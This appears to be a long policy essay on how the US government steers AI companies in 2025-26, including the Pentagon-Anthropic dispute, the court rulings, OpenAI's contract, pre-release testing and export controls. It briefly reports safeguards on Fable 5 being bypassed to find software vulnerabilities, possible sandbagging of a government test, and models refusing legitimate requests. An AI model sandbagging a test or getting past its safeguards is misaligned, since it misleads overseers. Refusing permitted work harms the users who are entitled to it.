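The participants gave a 46% probability that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would be in charge of a government-led project, mainly because national security would be the most likely reason to start one. An estimate based on the historical cases was 77%, but the organisers had not calculated it before the workshop. One reason for expecting civilian control was that the Energy Department has more large computers and more experience of working with contractors through its national laboratories.

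### The case for public AI

A government could also build its own models without merging or taking over the companies. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) proposed this in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, the Vanderbilt paper that Lockwood criticised. They also wanted rules for private companies, which might bar a chip maker from owning a cloud service or require a cloud company to serve all customers on equal terms.

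They also argued that, if superintelligence appeared, public employees should be the first to encounter it. These employees would work in a classified facility and could answer to the public for their decisions, while companies would face commercial pressure to release a system before testing it properly. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and dangerous diseases.

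Lockwood replied that companies already protect their training facilities at least as well as classified data centres are protected, because they fear the same foreign spies. In his view, the government's record with nuclear secrets is little evidence of whether it protects secrets better than industry, since companies are not allowed to compete with it there. He also doubted that a company would give the public immediate access to a superintelligence, because it would cost so much to run. But a high running cost gives the company a reason to start selling access quickly.

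His point about funding is harder to answer. When Congress fails to pass a budget, a government data centre could sit idle for weeks, which would be very expensive if it held thousands of AI chips. Lockwood went through such a funding gap while working for a contractor, which kept paying him. A laboratory run by a contractor might therefore cope better than a purely federal one, but a long enough gap would stop both.

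Lockwood also argued that the government led the moon landings and the development of nuclear weapons because there was no profit in them, whereas AI makes money. If he is right, the 78% figure for megaprojects is a poor guide to AI, because many of those projects had no obvious private investor. But profit only explains why companies are willing to pay for AI, and gives them no reason to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

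He considered it impractical for the government to build rival frontier models just to study their safety, and preferred cooperation with the companies. Cooperation would be much cheaper, but the government would need some right to inspect the companies' models, and staff who could understand what the inspections found. A smaller public programme could give those staff some experience of building models without matching the companies' spending.

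### Would one project be more secure?

Supporters of a government project cite security most often. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might set up and protect such a project, said that American frontier laboratories were almost certainly "CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had spies or other access inside them. Aschenbrenner thought that China could simply steal a finished model. Lockwood's claim that these companies are as secure as classified sites contradicts both, but he gave no test results to support it.

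Even if the companies are insecure, the government could protect several of them without merging them. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) found it unclear whether a merger would improve security. A merged project would have more to spend on protection and fewer separate systems to defend. But it might not have fewer components, and its importance could provoke bigger attacks earlier.

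The best argument for a single project is that when several companies have similar models, a thief can attack whichever company has the worst security. With several projects, more people also know the secrets. A single project removes the choice of target, but it puts everything in one place. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos despite the Manhattan Project's tight government security.

### Racing and concentrated power

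Merging the American projects would stop them racing each other, which would reduce the incentive to cut corners on safety, but it could intensify the race with China. Hadshar and Davidson suggested that China might speed up its own work or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. It might also be harder to pause a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China, even when a pause mattered most and the project had a larger lead.

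Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected a government project to use its lead to gain time for safety. That requires officials who recognise a serious warning and are willing to act on it. He admitted he was not confident that a government project would be competent at this, but leaving it to companies seemed worse to him.

The other main drawback is that one organisation would hold so much power. Customers and researchers would have no rival Western project to turn to, and the rest of the world might get less access to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson also thought that greater integration with the US government would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner thought that courts, elections and the separation of powers had been used to restrain governments for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements had failed their first test.

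Aschenbrenner compared a government to a single chief executive who commands a superintelligence, and the government looks safer in that comparison. But if several companies have similar systems, none of them has that much power, and the government can still regulate them all. His argument is stronger if one company is likely to pull far ahead, because keeping the companies' projects separate would then do little to spread power.

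Hadshar and Davidson concluded that it was very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse overall, but they tentatively guessed that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. Their guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%, which they recognised was lower than many other people's estimates. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer projects that could go wrong.

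Vetting staff, protecting data centres and testing models would be useful for security whether there was one project or several, and the government could require all of them without owning a company. Merging the projects would be much harder to reverse than these measures, so it needs stronger evidence than the forecasts and historical counts provide.

Hadshar and Davidson recommended making either arrangement safer rather than campaigning for a merger. Some of that work has begun. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government has central control. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because so few members of Congress had known about the Manhattan Project.

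## 2025 and 2026: the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

The Pentagon has mostly bought AI models that companies had already built, rather than building its own. As a customer, it can choose among suppliers, but they can attach conditions to their products or stop selling them. Google and SpaceX had both limited military uses of their technology before its dispute with Anthropic.

In 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google could only withdraw, and the Pentagon carried on with other companies. SpaceX had more power over Ukraine's forces than Google had over the Pentagon, because they depended on its Starlink satellite network for communications and had no good substitute. SpaceX also ran the network itself, so it could decide where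 the service worked during the fighting. In 2022 its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. The next year SpaceX said it had also limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

### Five ways to buy AI

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that suppliers routinely restrict how the government uses their products. How far they can restrict it depends partly on how the government buys, and she describes five common ways it does so.

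| Route | How it works | Whose terms apply by default |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | An agency buys a product already on general sale | The supplier's, including its acceptable-use policy |
| Licence upgrade | An agency adds AI features, such as Microsoft's Copilot, to software it already licenses | Those of the existing licence, which are usually the supplier's |
| Government-wide schedule | An agency orders under a master agreement negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency | Those of the master agreement, which the agency can rarely change |
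| Negotiated contract | The agency and the supplier bargain under the standard federal purchasing rules | Neither side's, but the agency has the most room to ask for its own |
| Other transaction agreement | The two sides bargain outside those rules, for research, prototypes or some production | Neither side's |

An agency might buy a standard chatbot subscription whose terms forbid identifying people in photographs. The agency can ask the supplier to drop that condition, but the supplier can refuse or charge more. If the chatbot came as part of a larger software licence, the agency might have to renegotiate the whole licence to change one condition.

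A negotiated contract would give the agency more influence, but agencies often avoid negotiating for AI because it is slow. The commercial routes let suppliers limit the government's use of AI. They also make it hard for officials to obtain audit rights, data protection and safeguards against dependence on one supplier, which Tillipman considers the more serious harm. The government's recent push towards commercial products makes both problems more common.

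The military can also get a model through another company's product. Anthropic's AI model Claude runs on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that the developer's own agreement with the government may then not fully determine how the military uses the model. Some of the terms may be in the developer's contract with the company that built the larger system.

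### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2025 the Pentagon signed "other transaction" agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic received its agreement in July. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

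Anthropic's policy for military users had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans, because it could not see the military's requests or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

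In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", meaning that the law, but not the company's own policy, would limit what the military did with Claude. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the department in a memo on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering safeguards built into the software as well as conditions in the contract.

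Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the official leading the negotiations, that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. On surveillance, he said AI could do things that existing law was not written to address. For example, AI could combine millions of separate records, each of which the government may lawfully hold, into detailed profiles of ordinary people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

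Besides the wording, Michael objected to a suggestion he said Anthropic had made at a December meeting, that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

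On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That would treat Claude as essential to national security, although the supply chain designation would treat it as a danger.

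Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formalised the designation under two laws on March 3, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

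### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law had its own route for appeals. Both laws let the Pentagon protect its computer systems by excluding a supplier, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
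| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on August 27 | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 |

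Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required its intelligence chief to write the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

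The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In mid-March Michael said Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon and its main contractors test each new version before using it, and Lin noted that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing.

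Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She relied partly on Hegseth's accusations of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and on Michael's written statement that the risk increased when the company became more hostile in the press. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

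Lin wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it had sometimes refused requests from government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

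The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He gave little weight to Anthropic's inability to alter an installed model, because the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic would also train. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

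Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive interference, because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This is a serious objection to the majority's reading, because every developer decides what its models will refuse to do. Katsas did point to actual refusals and a specific dispute, which narrows the ruling somewhat. But the main refusals in the California record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those refusals are weak evidence of how the military version would behave in combat.

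The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, section 3252, but the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's public advocacy for years, and had even given it a large contract, then acted when the negotiations failed. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years, and that officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

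Michael's memo supports part of each account, because it lists both Anthropic's contract terms and its statements to the press as reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, which is very strong evidence that the refusal mattered. The refusal is a weaker explanation for the scale of the response, because a customer who only wanted different terms could have bought from another company and had no need to forbid its other suppliers from dealing with Anthropic.

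### What is still in force

After both rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors remain blocked. The government has still dealt with Anthropic during the litigation. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and the court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Separately, in June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models under export controls.

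The designation Lin struck down had a narrower legal effect than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Justice Department lawyers told her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley. They said contractors could even use Claude as a general tool for writing military software, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

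Companies may not have drawn such fine distinctions from a public threat by the defence secretary. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had an interest in a high estimate, but the government did not rebut it. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation during the case, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

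On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own statements described different threats.

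The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, but the prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. The company said the agreement protected the same two limits, but it also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed".

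The contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and established safety procedures. It refers to existing rules, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's wording mostly forbids what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where the law allowed them.

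Repeating the law in a contract can still help. OpenAI could not easily sue on behalf of an American whom the government had spied on illegally, but it could argue that the government had broken their agreement. OpenAI also says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not permit more uses. That would be a real restriction, but Tillipman found only limited support for this in the published text, which gives a date for the weapons directive but does not make clear whether later versions would replace it.

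OpenAI announced amendments on March 2, after criticism from the public and employees of AI companies. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The word "intentionally" may leave a large gap. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes detailed profiles of 200 Americans. The analyst did not set out to monitor them, so the Pentagon could say it had followed the contract. Tillipman thinks the contract would need to define surveillance to include foreseeable results like these, or require officials to handle them under special procedures.

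OpenAI's technical controls may matter more than the wording of its contract. The company says its models will run only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones, and that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. This software includes classifiers, which check how people use a model and can block some requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances will also take part in the deployment.

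The Pentagon objected to Anthropic because it did not want a company to limit military operations. Yet OpenAI, under its arrangement as the company describes it, might have more control during an operation than Anthropic had. The published text does not settle what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses, while OpenAI could cite its discretion over the software. Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would expect OpenAI to remove the block.

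### Which limits work in time

The limits in these agreements differ in when they take effect. An officer might ask a model to use phone location data to identify everyone who attended a political protest. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the contract, the model may answer at once and the supplier may never find out. A classifier could block the request before the officer gets a list.

| Limit | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
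|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Before it does the task | It may refuse legitimate requests, or comply with harmful ones |
| Running only in the cloud | Before use on equipment that cannot connect to the cloud | A weapon with a data link might still use a model remotely |
| Classifiers run by the supplier | Before or during the use | The Pentagon may be able to demand their removal |
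| Supplier's staff with clearances | During the use, if they see it | They may have no power to stop it |
| Ban written into the contract | Before the use if officials obey it; otherwise afterwards | The supplier may not know about a breach |
| Ending the contract | After a breach | The military may already depend on the model |
| Formal dispute or lawsuit | Often months or years later | The usual remedy is money |

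A written ban is still worth having, because officials often follow agreements they have signed. But if they believe a use is allowed, the supplier usually cannot stop it in time. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government typically has to keep working and seek payment later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the law that sets this procedure, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

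A company might not be able to end a contract during a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely heavily on Claude, which was proposing targets in the military campaign in Iran. According to that report, if Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

Technical limits take effect sooner, but they give a company power over decisions it may not fully understand. A classifier cannot have all the information a commander has, and a mistaken refusal could lead to deaths. Altman told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack [safety software] annoys them".

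Competition also weakens these limits. Altman expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, not including Anthropic. Having many suppliers protects the military if one fails or withdraws. It also means that when a company refuses a use, the work may simply go to a competitor, unless most of the leading developers refuse it too.

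### Whether officials or suppliers should set the limits

The first argument for the government's position is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know in advance what a system will do. Requiring an officer to call a company for permission during an attack would be dangerous even if the company nearly always agreed.

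Anthropic accepted part of this argument. In his public refusal, Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier can rule out a use as a condition of sale.

The government's argument is a good reason to choose a supplier with fewer conditions, but a much weaker reason to punish one that rejects its terms, since officials keep full authority over operations if they buy elsewhere. Government lawyers said that simply ending Anthropic's contracts would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin replied that the ordinary purchasing rules seemed to cover subcontractors too, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

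The supplier's argument for setting limits is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei said Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, not from any judgement about how the military conducts operations. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Pentagon had the formal authority to decide, but Anthropic had information the Pentagon needed to decide well. Under the *Boyle* defence, which courts already apply to companies that build military equipment, a supplier loses its protection from lawsuits if it hides a known danger from the government. Punishing companies for stubbornness could make them less willing to report such dangers.

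But a ban, unlike a warning, takes the decision away from officials. Anthropic's expertise supports its position on autonomous weapons better than its position on surveillance. Engineers can measure how often a model mistakes a civilian for a soldier, and the Pentagon can run the same tests. How much the government should know about its citizens is mainly a political question, on which the company has no special knowledge. Its best argument on surveillance is that a business can usually refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as Google did with Project Maven, and the government can look for another supplier.

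A company's freedom to refuse has limits. If only one company could supply a technology the country urgently needed, its refusal would affect everyone and the case for compelling it would be stronger. In February 2026 the Pentagon was not in that position, since Hegseth himself told Amodei that it had many other suppliers.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

Tillipman thinks a contract is the wrong place to settle these questions. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it whenever they agree to. OpenAI revised its surveillance terms within days, and the public learned of the change from Altman's social media post. A statute would apply to every supplier, and legislators would have to debate it in public. Americans' protection from surveillance would also not depend on a company's bargaining power.

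Congress legislates slowly, and a law that named particular technologies could soon be out of date. The government would still be the first to interpret the law, often in secret, so the law would need to give judges, inspectors or legislators the power to see what the military had done. Contracts have the same problem, and fewer people can see a contract than a law.

Most of the rules that OpenAI's contract cites were not written for modern AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act dates from 1978, and the law restricting the military's role in domestic policing dates from 1878. The contract also cites two rules that can be changed without a vote in Congress: a presidential order on intelligence, which a president can replace, and the directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

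The executive branch has meanwhile tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian contracts. By March 2026, GSA had proposed requiring these contracts to allow AI to be used for "any lawful" government purpose. Its draft would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Tillipman called on Congress and the courts to answer the underlying questions. The two courts have since ruled on how the government may exclude a supplier, but neither decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

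## 2026: steering AI companies without a contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a purchase, but officials can also pressure AI companies without buying anything from them. In 2026 the federal government asked to test models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two products, and got six companies to sign a list of safety promises. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

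### Access to models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement led to an executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
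2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to a few banks and hospitals on October 1 could let officials start testing on September 1, and might not sell it to everyone until November. Because the test measures hacking ability, the procedure could miss a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

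The order lets the government inspect a model only if the developer agrees, and it expressly does not require new models to be licensed or approved. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system this way, because the order invokes no existing statute that would allow one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the voluntary system could fail. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find a danger. The government would also collect sensitive details about powerful models, which would make its computers a more attractive target. The idea was not entirely new to OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had agreements to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test their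 major models.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Semafor reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing, and that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

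This secrecy weakens political accountability. The government may need to classify the test itself, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it. But members of Congress cannot ask whether officials followed the procedure without knowing what it is.

### How Commerce withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or provide it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

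Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to an order about foreigners by shutting off both models for everyone, including American customers. The government had used its power over release after the models were already out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted the odd result that the Pentagon considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use while Commerce considered its models too dangerous for foreigners.

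The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models, including some from competitors, so other researchers could repeat the tests. The government published no evidence of its own. Anthropic's account is therefore better supported than the government's, at least for the technique in Amazon's report.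 The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China would use the technique to reach Mythos, but that explanation relies on anonymous sources.

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to:

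- give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- tell them quickly about serious misuse and ways round those safeguards
- supply staff and computing power for joint research
- help write a common security standard for the industry.

Besides getting a delay, the government influenced the design of a product it had not commissioned and gained promises of future inspection. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented some of these commitments as conditions for lifting the controls, according to The Next Web. A company cannot easily refuse such conditions while its best product is off the market.

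### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. This power normally applies to sending goods, software or technical information abroad. It can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

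Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the deemed export rule does not fit a chatbot well. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules. Commerce had also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries.

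The government could answer that a competitor can learn from a model's replies. In "distillation", a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay counters that programmers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from finished software to its source code, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished software as a deemed export.

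Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority "plausible". He suggested that some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. That could justify restricting those answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole, so the objection to Commerce's theory looks stronger, at least for people using the model inside the United States.

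Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and courts often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply. An agency can therefore use a legally doubtful power for a few weeks, get what it wants and avoid a ruling.

### Does this amount to licensing?

While Fable 5 was still off the market, OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.6. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get the model at first. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release.

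Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the voluntary framework and the government's treatment of the two companies together amount to a licensing system in practice. No law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner repeated the argument in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, in October.

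OpenAI's public statements are good evidence that the government influenced one release, but the company may have accepted a short delay to stay on good terms with officials rather than out of fear. Two releases in one summer are also too few to establish a general rule. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the power to delay a launch, but the arrangement is less orderly than ordinary licensing, in which a company can usually read the standard, find out why it failed and appeal.

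Some of the order's critics would prefer a real licensing law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's concern that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no legal standard for using it. An article in War on the Rocks proposed creating a review agency by statute. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

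Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow access to the courts and possibly let Congress reverse the decision. He wants these safeguards because the power could be abused. As a hypothetical example, he writes that an administration acting under secret rules could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

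R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to the government having the power to switch off a model at all. All software has vulnerabilities that need fixing, and R Street asks whether the government can now switch off an American model every time somebody reports one. This is a strong objection to the June order if Anthropic's account of the flaw is right, but a weaker objection to the power itself, because a future model could have a flaw that really does let thousands of people attack hospitals, and its developer might be slow to withdraw it.

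### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
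- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It also had no timetable until the White House announced one on December 3, after a meeting with the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

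| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first review by the board committee |

The accord deals mainly with inspection, but each company hires its own auditor and the findings go to its own board. The companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain date, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The accord also has no equivalent to the rules for financial audits. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but securities law makes them publish the auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the audit firms.

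The accord may still have some force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the government's AI task force, which met the companies in December. The FTC can take action against a company that deceives consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it could face a similar case. But the FTC would have to choose to bring one, under a president who has told the industry to police itself.

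### What the states require

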